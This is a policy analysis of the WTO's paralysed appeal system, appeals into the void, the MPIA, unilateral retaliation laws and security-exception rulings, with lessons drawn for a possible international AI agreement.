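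Galbraith and Wu (2026) report in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* that the panel assessing this defence accepted forced labour and theft as moral concerns, but not unfair competition or coercion. China had submitted evidence that the United States itself pursued dominance in energy, semiconductors and AI through subsidies and executive orders. The panel therefore found it hard to believe that Americans had a general moral objection to such policies.

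The panel then looked for signs that Congress had designed the bonus to protect morals. The law did not mention morals, and senior officials had promoted it as industrial policy. A project built with Chinese steel could still get the basic credit. Steel from American allies disqualified a project from the bonus just as Chinese steel did, yet even under the strictest threshold, up to 45 per cent of a qualifying project's components could come from China. The panel rejected the defence without needing to consider whether the bonus was necessary to protect morals.

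The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026. The United States appealed on 23 February. The DSB had been due to consider adopting the report the next day, but SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) records that the item was taken off the agenda. At the same meeting, the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time, according to Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026).

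The October deadline therefore had no legal force, and China cannot ask the DSB for permission to retaliate. China had also challenged a tax credit for clean vehicles, but it dropped that claim after Congress ended the credit in a 2025 tax law.

The option of a void appeal may also have affected how the United States argued the case. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who thought a defence based on conservation or health would have been more plausible. Tucker suspects that the Trump administration would rather lose than defend Biden's climate policy. Naidu adds that the quality of a defence matters less when a government can keep its measure after losing.

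### Who appeals into the void

By July 2026, according to Naidu, governments had appealed more than thirty panel reports to an Appellate Body that cannot hear them. The count may include some appeals that governments filed before December 2019 in the hope of a hearing. Respondents blocked slightly fewer reports, 28, in the whole history of the GATT.

The United States made it possible to appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, but developing countries have filed more than half of these appeals. Naidu lists China, the Dominican Republic, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Morocco, Pakistan, Panama, Thailand and Türkiye.

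The EU has also appealed into the void, although it is one of the main critics of the practice. In November 2025 it appealed a panel report on its duties on Indonesian steel (Bahamas Trade Info, *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case*, 2025). It defended the appeal in *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Indonesia had turned down an offer of appeal arbitration and had itself appealed into the void after losing to the EU over nickel ore. The practice is likely to spread, because a government that always complies with rulings against it gains nothing from winning if its opponents don't do the same.

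Some losing governments still accept a ruling. Nine months before the steel appeal, the DSB adopted a panel report in another case that Indonesia brought against the EU, over palm oil. The EU could have appealed that report too, but did not.

In other disputes, the two sides have delayed adoption of the ruling while they negotiate. In April 2023 a panel ruled against India's tariffs on some electronic goods in a case brought by Chinese Taipei, the name Taiwan uses at the WTO. Third World Network reported that the DSB had already postponed adoption eight times when the two sides asked in April 2026 for a further delay until 27 October. The draft decision let either side ask later for adoption by reverse consensus, unless one of them appealed first. Chinese Taipei could therefore keep using the ruling as a basis for talks, but India could block its adoption at any time by appealing.

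China and Türkiye are doing the same with a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles. In November they obtained a delay until 17 December.

### The interim appeal arrangement

Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among themselves. The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) dates from 30 April 2020 and uses Article 25 of the DSU, which lets two members settle a dispute by arbitration. Participants promise one another not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it cannot function. If one of them wants to appeal a panel's findings, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear the appeal.

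An arbitration award binds both sides without adoption by the DSB. The DSU's rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it, so the winner can still obtain authorization to retaliate if the loser does nothing.

Membership of the MPIA is growing. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *MPIA Update* (2025), the arrangement had 29 parties in June 2025, counting the EU and its member states as one. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 parties as of March 2026, including China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Counting the EU's 27 member states separately brings the total to 61 WTO members. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Türkiye are not parties.

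In the EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AS DELIVERED AT THE REGULAR DSB MEETING* (2026), the EU said the MPIA covers 60 per cent of world trade. That figure presumably includes participants' trade with non-participants, which the MPIA does not protect. China, for example, is a participant but could not use the MPIA in its dispute with the United States over clean-energy credits, because the United States is not.

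Arbitrators issued the first MPIA award in December 2022, in an EU case against Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries. The dispute then went through the usual compliance review, and the DSB adopted the compliance panel's report in November 2025.

A note by the law firm Aceris Law discusses the second award, which came in July 2025. The EU had challenged a Chinese policy that let courts forbid patent owners to pursue lawsuits in other countries. A panel had rejected most of the EU's case, but the arbitrators reversed the panel on the main point. China, a large power, therefore lost an appeal before a body it had joined voluntarily.

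Two awards are too few to judge how well the arrangement works, though it may also lead participants to settle earlier or accept the panel's report, because they know they cannot avoid a ruling.

Governments outside the MPIA can make the same promise for a single dispute. The EU and Türkiye did so in a case about medicines, which went to appeal arbitration in 2022. In 2026 the EU and Indonesia agreed to allow appeal arbitration in their palm-oil dispute, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting* (2026). Such promises are easiest to obtain before either side knows who has won.

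### Where reform stands

In June 2022 the WTO's ministers committed to talks aimed at having a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024. The Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) describes what followed. Marco Molina, the Guatemalan diplomat coordinating the talks, produced a draft text in February 2024. A week later Guatemala had reportedly dismissed Molina, and the talks ended. An ambassador restarted the work, but members missed the deadline. The blog found no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024.

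The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 did not change this. Ministers spent a day on WTO reform without a meaningful outcome. In *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, Lari-Williams calls dispute settlement a "footnote" at the conference. Talks on dispute settlement have since continued in the DSB, separately from those on subsidies, development and decision-making.

The autumn talks were mostly about preparation. In September members agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history and the earlier proposals, according to the Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). On 27 October they held a session on alternatives to litigation and making panel reports final. A third session, on access for poorer countries, followed on 24 November. In the wider reform talks, members are aiming for some kind of result at the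 next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

If panel reports were final, a losing government could not appeal, and the DSB could adopt every report by reverse consensus. But nobody could correct a panel's mistakes, which the Appellate Body was created to do. The EU, for example, would have lost its patent case against China if the panel's report had been final.

Members have discussed ways to reduce this risk. Third World Network reported in May 2026 that the DSB's new chair, Ambassador Patriota, had recalled earlier work on which errors should justify an appeal. Members had also looked at giving panels a better chance to fix mistakes before they issue a final report.

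Brazil has proposed a simpler first step, a political commitment not to appeal into the void. Members could make that promise without amending the DSU, but they could also break it when they lost an important case.

None of these ideas has American support so far. The United States said in April that members should first consider whether a reformed system was possible at all. The EU wants the court back, but Naidu points out that in its January 2026 reform paper, the EU postponed talks on dispute settlement until "the conditions are right". Naidu reads this as an attempt to gain concessions on subsidies and decision-making first.

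Meanwhile, some governments have passed laws that let them retaliate after a blocked appeal without WTO authorization.

### Vetoes over appointments

The United States could disable the system because the DSU requires consensus for Appellate Body appointments and delays adoption of a panel report until any appeal ends, however long that takes. If the negotiators had decided either point differently, one WTO member could not have enabled every losing government to block a ruling by appealing it.

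The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid the first problem by letting judges stay in office until they are replaced, or by having a named official fill any seat that stays empty for too long. The WTO already uses the second method for panels, whose members the Director-General can choose. The MPIA's participants, however, replaced half of its pool of arbitrators by consensus in June 2025, so a participant that turned against the arrangement could block appointments in the same way.

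The drafters could address the second problem with a time limit, after which the first ruling takes effect if nobody has decided the appeal. On its own, a time limit would give a state that expected to win its cases a reason to keep the appeal court empty, so it would work better with a rule that fills the seats.

Neither rule would settle a disagreement about how far judges may go in interpreting an agreement. Successive US administrations have complained about the Appellate Body, and without the veto the United States might have ignored more rulings or left the WTO. A powerful state might also refuse to join an AI agreement if it had no influence over who judged it.

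States could keep some control by reserving the power to jointly overrule an interpretation. WTO members can already adopt a binding interpretation by a three-quarters majority, though this does not help a state that most of the others disagree with. In an agreement between two states, such as the United States and China, each side could veto any joint decision, so an outsider would have to appoint adjudicators when the two could not agree.

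## When do states retaliate without authorization, and is it lawful?

Article 23 of the DSU forbids WTO members from retaliating without authorization. But since appeals stopped, the EU and Brazil have passed laws that let them do so. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners without first winning a WTO case against any of them.

### What Article 23 forbids

Under Article 23, a member may not decide for itself that a breach has occurred or how long the other side has to comply.

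Article 23 bans unauthorized retaliation even when the retaliating member is right about the breach. On 3 March 1999, during the banana dispute, the United States began demanding bonds to cover 100 per cent duties on selected European goods. The DSB authorized retaliation nearly seven weeks later, but a panel still found that the early demands had broken Article 23.

The European Communities also challenged Section 301 itself. The law gave the US Trade Representative 18 months to decide whether another country was denying American rights under a trade agreement. A WTO case could take longer, so the Trade Representative might have to declare a breach before the DSB had ruled.

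The panel, whose report the DSB adopted in January 2000, agreed that this was a problem. It reasoned that a law reserving the right to make such a decision could discourage trade even if nobody used that right, so the law's wording appeared to break Article 23. But when Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it also approved a statement promising that the Trade Representative would rely on rulings adopted by the DSB. American lawyers repeated the promise to the panel. The panel accepted Section 301 on that basis and warned that its finding would no longer hold if the United States withdrew the promise.

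The promise left a large gap because Section 301 also allows tariffs against foreign practices that the United States considers unreasonable, even if they break no agreement.

### The tariffs on China

In 2018 the United States used Section 301 to put tariffs on Chinese goods, after its investigation concluded that China pressured American companies to hand over technology and supported the theft of trade secrets. China challenged two rounds of these tariffs in WTO dispute DS543: a 25 per cent duty on about $34 billion of yearly imports, and a duty on about $200 billion that started at 10 per cent and rose to 25.

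The panel ruled in September 2020 that the duties exceeded American tariff ceilings and that they broke most-favoured-nation treatment because they applied only to China. The United States had invoked the exception for public morals, as it later did over its clean-energy credits. The panel accepted that rules against theft and unfair competition could reflect public morals, but found that the United States had not explained how taxing these particular goods helped protect those morals.

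So a government gains little by arguing that it never accused the other side of breaking WTO law. That argument may avoid a violation of Article 23, but a tariff above the agreed ceiling is still a breach. The United States appealed the ruling that October, when the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear the case. China had not waited for the ruling either, and had imposed its own tariffs on American goods in 2018.

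### Türkiye's answer to the steel tariffs

Türkiye tried to justify its retaliation under a different WTO agreement. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions on national-security grounds. Türkiye responded with extra duties of 4 to 70 per cent on American goods such as nuts, rice, tobacco and coal.

Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, a country may temporarily restrict a surge of imports, and the exporting countries may withdraw equivalent concessions in return, sometimes without waiting for a ruling. Türkiye argued that the US steel tariffs were safeguards, regardless of what the United States called them.

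The panel disagreed in December 2023. According to Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global*, the panel found that the United States had imposed the tariffs for national-security reasons, so the safeguards agreement did not apply. Türkiye's duties therefore had to meet the ordinary rules, but they exceeded its tariff ceilings on 201 categories of goods.

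A year earlier, another panel had upheld Türkiye's own complaint against the steel tariffs. The panels thus found that the United States had broken the rules with its tariffs and that Türkiye had broken them by retaliating. A spokesperson for the US Trade Representative said it was contradictory to sue at the WTO and retaliate unilaterally at the same time. Each government appealed the ruling it had lost, so neither ruling took effect.

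### Laws that still require a panel ruling

In February 2021, the EU amended its Enforcement Regulation, which governs its trade retaliation. The EU can now retaliate if it has won before a WTO panel, the other side has appealed to the non-functioning Appellate Body, and that side has not agreed to appeal arbitration. The regulation now also covers services and intellectual property. In July 2023, the European Commission consulted companies about using it against Indonesia over nickel ore, but the two sides concluded talks on a trade agreement in 2025.

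Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. According to Vidigal and Coelho, the law allows Brazil to retaliate only if a panel has upheld at least part of its complaint and the other side has filed an appeal that nobody can hear. Brazil then has to give 60 days' notice, and it must withdraw the retaliation if a revived Appellate Body later changes the panel's recommendations.

Under both laws, an independent panel still decides whether there was a breach. But no arbitrator checks the amount of retaliation, so the retaliating government calculates the harm itself.

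### Laws that require no ruling

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, adopted in November 2023, applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a change in EU policy. A dispute over Taiwan hastened its adoption, according to *The Anti-Coercion Instrument* (Peters and Abrahamsson, 2026). After Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office there, China blocked Lithuanian goods and threatened European multinationals. The EU brought a WTO case, but suspended it in January 2024 and let it lapse.

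Brazil's Economic Reciprocity Law of April 2025 began as a bill that a member of Brazil's Congress proposed in 2023 in response to the EU. The bill would have made exporters to Brazil follow Brazilian environmental standards, much as the EU planned to do with its deforestation rules. After the United States announced worldwide tariffs, Brazil's Congress rewrote the bill and passed it unanimously.

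The law lets Brazil respond if another country tries to coerce it, breaks a trade agreement or sets environmental requirements stricter than Brazil's own. Brazil can do so without a panel ruling or even a pending WTO case. The government may impose temporary measures while it considers lasting ones, which require a 30-day public consultation. It may suspend intellectual-property rights only if other responses would not work.

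China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows the government to freeze assets, refuse visas and deport people in response to conduct that harms China's "sovereignty, security or development" interests. The law does not define these interests.

| Law | Who decides that the other side did wrong | Limit on the response |
|---|---|---|
| EU Enforcement Regulation, after a blocked appeal | A WTO panel | In line with the trade harm |
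| Brazil's 2022 law, after a blocked appeal | A WTO panel | No more than the trade harm |
| EU Anti-Coercion Instrument | EU governments, by qualified majority | Proportionate to the injury |
| Brazil's 2025 law | The Brazilian government | Proportionate to the economic harm |
| China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | The Chinese government | No calculated limit |

### How governments answered the tariffs of 2025

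On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on imports from almost every country, with higher rates for many of them. He warned individual governments by letter that if they raised their own tariffs in response, the United States would raise its rate by the same amount. Vidigal and Coelho find that only Canada and China retaliated.

In March, Canada put 25 per cent tariffs on C$30 billion of American goods in response to earlier US tariffs. It lifted most of them that September. China matched the American increases until US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 per cent. In May, the two sides agreed to cut these rates temporarily to 30 and 10 per cent.

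The EU prepared to retaliate but did not. In July it adopted tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them after reaching a framework agreement with the United States. In January 2026, when Trump was threatening tariffs to make Denmark sell Greenland, President Macron of France urged the EU to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument. That spring, Peters and Abrahamsson found that the EU had still never used it.

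Trade dependence explains much of this restraint. Mexico sends 85 per cent of its exports to the United States, and those sales amount to roughly 27 per cent of its economic output. India sends about 20 per cent of its exports there, and taxing American goods would also have raised prices at home.

Dependence explains Brazil's restraint less well. Brazil buys more goods from the United States than it sells there, and China and the EU are both larger markets for its exports. In July 2025 Trump announced a total tariff of 50 per cent on Brazil, partly over the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil did not retaliate, but requested WTO consultations, wrote procedures for using its new law and kept negotiating. American and Brazilian companies lobbied for exemptions. By 20 November the United States had removed all the additional tariffs from 36 per cent of Brazil's exports to it, including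 coffee and beef, but 22 per cent still faced rates of 40 or 50 per cent.

Vidigal and Coelho write that Brazil's strategy of preparing retaliation without using it "appears to have fully paid off", because Brazil got relief without the concessions that others made. But the threat may have contributed little. They themselves think Brazil's main leverage is the cost that tariffs on its exports impose on American industry and consumers. The remaining emergency tariffs ended because the US Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026, which helped every country, and by July Brazil faced new tariffs.

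### Brazil's complaint over the Section 301 duties (DS646)

The United States based the new tariffs on Section 301, which the Supreme Court's ruling had not affected. A 25 per cent duty took effect on 22 July 2026, after an investigation of Brazilian policies, including those on online speech, electronic payments, ethanol and deforestation. A 12.5 per cent duty followed two days later, after an investigation of 60 economies that the United States accused of weak enforcement against forced labour. Both duties have exemptions, but some goods are subject to both, for a total of 37.5 per cent. Brazil's trade ministry puts the affected exports at $9.3 billion (Lima, 2026, *EUA barram primeira tentativa do Brasil de abrir painel na OMC*).

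The WTO circulated Brazil's request for consultations on 30 July, according to Xinhua's *Brazil initiates WTO dispute consultations over additional duties imposed by U.S* (2026). Talks on 25 September failed. According to the WTO, Brazil asked the DSB for a panel on 24 November, and the United States objected, saying its investigations addressed longstanding concerns about harmful Brazilian policies. A respondent can block a panel only once. Brazil can ask again on 17 December, according to Lima, so the case still had no panel in early December.

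Brazil claims that the United States breached both the DSU and the GATT. The DSU claim presumably relies on Article 23. If so, a panel may have to decide whether the promise the United States made in 1994 still holds. Brazil could win without that claim, because the panel in DS543 ruled against similar US duties solely for breaching tariff ceilings and most-favoured-nation treatment. But the United States could again block adoption of the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

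Brazil is therefore also using its 2025 law. It opened the process on 13 August and asked for diplomatic consultations. President Lula said this was "to show that we are not to be taken lightly" but that he did not want a fight, as Savarese reported in *Brazil's Lula triggers reciprocity process against US tariffs* (2026). O Globo reported in *Empresários veem uso da reciprocidade como parte do processo de negociação* (2026) that business leaders saw the process as part of the negotiations. In July, unnamed sources had told Reuters that Brazil might target drug patents and royalties on films and television (*Lei da Reciprocidade*, 2026). The process now has a deadline of January 2027, according to Brasil de Fato's *Prazo até janeiro de 2027 para Lei de Reciprocidade devolve ônus comercial* (2026).

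On 25 November, the day after Brazil requested a panel, the United States proposed a 10 per cent tariff on Brazilian aircraft and higher duties on sugar. Vargas (2026) reports in *US Proposes 10% Tariff on Brazilian Jets* that shares in the aircraft maker Embraer fell about 6 per cent. The timing alone does not show that the request provoked the proposal.

The investigation of Brazil covered how the country treats online platforms and digital payments. A government that regulated American AI services could plausibly face a similar investigation.

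### Does a blocked ruling make retaliation lawful?

When the losing state has blocked a ruling, some governments try to justify unauthorized retaliation under the general law of countermeasures. Under that law, when one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may temporarily suspend its own obligations in order to make the first state comply.

The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for lawful countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, and its response must be proportionate to the injury. It may not take countermeasures while the dispute is before a tribunal that can issue a binding decision, but this restriction does not apply if the other state fails to carry out the dispute procedure in good faith.

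A 1978 arbitration between the United States and France supports this reasoning. The American airline Pan Am wanted to switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and French police stopped the passengers from getting off in Paris. The United States then moved to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this as a proportionate countermeasure, but said the right to begin countermeasures disappears once a tribunal has the means to protect the parties. A government whose opponent has appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, can argue that the WTO has lost those means and the right has returned.

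The argument against unauthorized retaliation is that WTO members gave up the right to it. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not apply where states have agreed on special rules for the consequences of a breach, and Article 23 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding appears to be such a rule. It makes no exception for blocked cases. The Commission's articles also require a state that takes countermeasures to keep following any dispute procedure that binds both sides.

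A government can appeal into the void in good faith. The DSU gives every losing party a right to appeal, and most governments that have appealed since 2019 did nothing to empty the Appellate Body. The panel report might also be wrong, as it was in the EU's patent case against China.

No WTO ruling has settled whether retaliation without authorization is lawful. The case for it seems strong against a government that has lost before a panel and refused appeal arbitration, because that government has turned down a working appeal and kept only the power to block the ruling. The case seems stronger still against the United States, which also blocks appointments to the Appellate Body. The EU's amended regulation fits this reasoning well, but Brazil's 2025 law fits it badly when Brazil uses it over an alleged breach of WTO rules that no panel has examined.

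The EU uses a different argument to defend its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which is that economic coercion can violate a rule of customary law against interfering in other states' affairs. Article 23 covers only redress under WTO agreements, so on this view it does not apply. But a retaliatory tariff above the EU's ceiling would still break the GATT, and a panel might not excuse it as a countermeasure.

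If a panel ruled against unilateral retaliation, the government that retaliated could also appeal, unless it had promised the complainant not to. The WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear the case, so an appeal would keep the ruling from becoming binding.

### What governments lose without a referee

Vidigal and Coelho cite the jurist Bruno Simma, who warned that countermeasures leave enforcement to each state's own judgement. In the dispute between Brazil and the United States, for example, the United States presents its duties as a response to unfair Brazilian policies, while Brazil regards the duties themselves as the breach. Until a neutral party rules on the dispute, each can describe its next tariff as a justified response.

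Self-restraint is also a poor substitute for an arbitrator's cap. Most of the new laws require a proportionate response, but governments tend to overestimate their losses, as Canada, Mexico and Antigua did in their claims against the United States. The losing side's estimates were usually no more reliable, so the two governments could not have just agreed on the amount.

A member that faces authorized retaliation has no right to respond with new tariffs. Unilateral retaliation has no such limit, so it can escalate. Within two weeks of the US tariff announcement of 2 April 2025, the United States had raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China had raised its tariffs on US goods to 125 per cent. Few other countries could have withstood that, which helps to explain why so many governments with a legal grievance did nothing.

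An AI agreement could limit these problems by stating what an injured state may do if the other side blocks a ruling. It could let that state retaliate on the basis of the first ruling if the respondent refuses any functioning appeal process, as the EU's regulation does, and have an arbitrator cap the retaliation without waiting for a political body's approval.

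## Does the security exception put AI beyond review?

A government can defend a trade barrier by calling it a security measure. The United States defended its steel tariffs this way, and governments could easily describe restrictions on foreign AI in the same terms. A measure covered by the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT does not break GATT rules. WTO members disagree about whether a panel or the government invoking the exception decides if a measure is covered.

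### What Article XXI allows

Under Article XXI(b), a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in one of three circumstances:

1. The action relates to fissionable materials, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, or to their raw materials.
2. It relates to traffic in arms, or to traffic in other goods that directly or indirectly serves to supply a military establishment.
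3. The member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers action under the United Nations Charter, such as sanctions.

*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) prints this text beside the matching provisions in the services (GATS) and intellectual-property (TRIPS) agreements. The TRIPS version is nearly identical. The GATS version replaces arms traffic with services that supply a military establishment, so a government could cite it to justify stopping a company from selling a foreign army access to an AI model.

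A clause is self-judging if the state relying on it decides for itself whether the conditions are met. The words "which it considers" clearly make part of Article XXI(b) self-judging, but they can be read in three ways. They may let the state decide only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or even whether one of the three listed circumstances exists. On the widest reading, a government's declaration of an emergency is enough to establish that one exists.

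Governments occasionally invoked the exception under the GATT. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) lists a 1975 Swedish footwear quota among the disputes. But no panel interpreted the clause until 2019.

### Russia–Traffic in Transit

After a change of government in 2014, Ukraine chose economic integration with the EU over an economic union with Russia. In 2016 Russia stopped trucks and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from entering directly from Ukraine. The cargo had to go through Belarus instead, and Russia banned some goods from transit altogether. When Ukraine sued, Russia replied that a WTO panel had no power to review a security measure.

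The panel rejected that argument in April 2019. Its report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), reasons that the three circumstances are meant to limit a state's discretion, and could not do so if the state alone decided whether they existed. The drafting history supported this reading. The negotiators had wanted to give governments "some latitude" over their security interests, and listed the circumstances to prevent abuse. The American negotiators had been thinking of 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but already needed to protect itself.

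The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they affect defence, military or public-order interests.

Russia barely described its emergency to the panel. It posed a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and foreign sanctions, then pointed to a Ukrainian document that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel accepted this description as sufficient and relied on UN resolutions to find that the emergency was real. The panel treated responsibility for the emergency as irrelevant, so Russia could benefit from a conflict in which the UN General Assembly had condemned Russia's own occupation of Ukrainian territory.

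The panel left Russia much more freedom on the other conditions. A state generally defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and may not simply relabel trade interests as security interests. The further the emergency is from war, the more fully the state must explain those interests. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect them. If it is, the state alone decides whether the measure is necessary, and the panel does not ask whether a milder one would have worked.

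The transit bans passed this test. Ukraine called them retaliation for its trade deal with the EU. The panel agreed that the bans were a direct response to the deal, but thought the deal could not be separated from the crisis that followed it. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for the bans and questions whether they were plausible security measures.

The DSB adopted the report three weeks later. The EU, Canada, Australia, Mexico and Türkiye welcomed or accepted the finding that panels could review the exception. The American delegate objected that Russia had presented no defence and that the panel had "made Russia's case for it". That criticism has some force, since the argument Russia won with was posed as a hypothetical question.

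### Saudi Arabia–Intellectual Property

On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia cut diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. That August, a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ began showing programmes that belonged to beIN, a Qatari sports channel. beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to sue, because Saudi Arabia had taken measures against anyone who showed sympathy for Qatar. The Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ.

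Qatar complained under TRIPS. In June 2020, as Weiler and colleagues' extracts show, the panel turned the reasoning of the Russian case into four questions:

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations?
2. Did the state act during it?
3. Has the state explained its essential security interests well enough for a panel to look for a link with the measure?
4. Is the measure so remote from the emergency that the state could not plausibly have considered it necessary?

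A panel decides the first two for itself as matters of fact, but on the other two it requires the state to meet only a low standard.

The panel found that the complete break in relations and the accusations of terrorism showed a crisis serious enough to count as an emergency. Keeping lawyers away from beIN was a plausible part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. But letting beoutQ operate was not a plausible part of that policy, because Saudi prosecutors could have charged it without dealing with any Qataris, and the piracy also harmed other owners of broadcasting rights, such as FIFA and England's Premier League. The plausibility test therefore has some effect, but the measure that failed it had no visible connection with the crisis.

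### Steel tariffs and Hong Kong labels

On 9 December 2022, the United States lost four cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye over its tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. Alexander (2023) writes in *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling* that the rulings' main effect was to quash the idea of unfettered discretion under Article XXI(b).

The United States had argued throughout that the exception was self-judging. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), it added in its closing statements that it had acted during an emergency, a worldwide excess of steelmaking capacity. Its evidence included statements from meetings of the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The WTO's 2022 report on China's complaint notes that these statements covered a range of economic and other topics. The panel concluded that the United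 States had not shown the kind of impact on international relations that the exception requires.

*Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022) asks how the case would have gone if the United States had named a different emergency. Citing tension with China might have given it a better argument against China, but could hardly have justified tariffs on Norwegian and Swiss metal.

Another panel ruled against the United States on 21 December. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, Washington required goods made there to be labeled "China" instead of "Hong Kong". The panel acknowledged that the United States and other members were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but found that the situation had not reached the "threshold of requisite gravity", the South China Morning Post reported.

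Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, list the panel's reasons. The panel had no evidence that any member had cut diplomatic or economic ties with China or Hong Kong. The American measures against Hong Kong affected only certain areas, and tariffs on Hong Kong's goods were largely unchanged. Chaisse and Olaoye doubt that stronger evidence about events in Hong Kong would have changed the result.

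This approach may encourage governments to act more harshly than they need to. *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) warns that a government might end economic relations to prove that an emergency exists, and restore them years later. María Pagán, the American ambassador to the WTO, complained that the rulings suggested a state could not protect itself until after "irreparable damage" had occurred, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says*. Her complaint exaggerates the strictness of the Russian ruling, which covers latent conflict and heightened tension. It is a fairer criticism of the ruling on Hong Kong.

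The United States refused to remove either the tariffs or the labelling rule, and it appealed both sets of reports into the void.

| Dispute | Did the panel find an emergency? | Did the exception apply? | What became of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–Traffic in Transit | Yes | Yes | The DSB adopted it in April 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia–Intellectual Property | Yes | To the obstacles for lawyers, but not to the failure to prosecute | Saudi Arabia appealed into the void, and Qatar dropped the case in 2022 after relations resumed |
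| US–Steel and Aluminium | No | No | The United States appealed into the void |
| US–Origin Marking | No | No | The United States appealed into the void in January 2023 |

Only one of these reports has become binding, and in that case the state invoking the exception won outright. No government has yet had to withdraw a measure because a panel rejected its security defence. A dispute between two MPIA participants, such as China and the EU, could still produce a binding decision on the issue, because they have promised each other not to block panel rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

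### The American position

The United States holds that a panel can only record that a member has invoked the exception, and it told the DSB so when India challenged the steel tariffs (United States, 2018). USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) describes the protection of essential security as an inherent right that WTO members never agreed to submit to legal review.

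In March 2026, shortly before the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, the United States proposed an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI and its counterparts in other WTO agreements. Each member would determine for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the three circumstances existed. If a member invoked the exception, a panel "would not review that invocation" and would only note it in its report.

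The paper's practical argument is that litigation over security is futile, because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. The American refusals after the 2022 rulings support this, though the United States is describing its own behaviour. An earlier paper, which USTR published in December 2025, argues that only a state can assess its security interests and what protects them. That is a good reason to let states judge whether a measure is necessary, as panels already do, but a weaker reason to let them judge whether there is a war.

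In its proposal, the United States also cites other trade agreements, saying that many of them leave security decisions to governments. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada does so very plainly, because it doesn't list the circumstances in which its security exception applies. But the contrast with the WTO exception can also support the panels' view, because it shows that governments can write a fully self-judging clause when they want one.

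The proposal has little chance of passing. An authoritative interpretation needs a three-quarters majority, and many members have supported review. Even Russia, which had argued in its own case that the exception was self-judging, agreed a year later in the Saudi case that a panel should decide whether an emergency existed. The disagreement also affects talks on restoring the Appellate Body, where the United States has made it a sticking point.

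### The risk to ordinary trade rules

Opponents object that full self-judging would exempt industrial policy from the rules. Ukraine made a legal version of this argument in its case against Russia. It argued that if nobody can review the exception, the government that broke a rule decides the outcome of the dispute itself, which Article 23 of the DSU forbids.

The economic version starts from the fact that the same measure can serve security or protectionism. A ban on foreign telecoms equipment may prevent spying, protect a domestic manufacturer, or do both. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* argues that no one can judge such a measure without breaking "national security" down into more specific aims. A panel cannot attempt that analysis if it may only note that a government has invoked the exception.

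The American papers give opponents some reason to worry. In the December 2025 paper, the United States says the WTO has no competence over security matters, "including economic security", and discusses industrial overcapacity and dependence on foreign suppliers at length. A government could describe support for almost any large industry in those terms. The American rule could also hurt the United States. If another country shut out American AI services and cited its essential security, a panel could only record that the country had cited it.

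### Keeping the measure and paying for it

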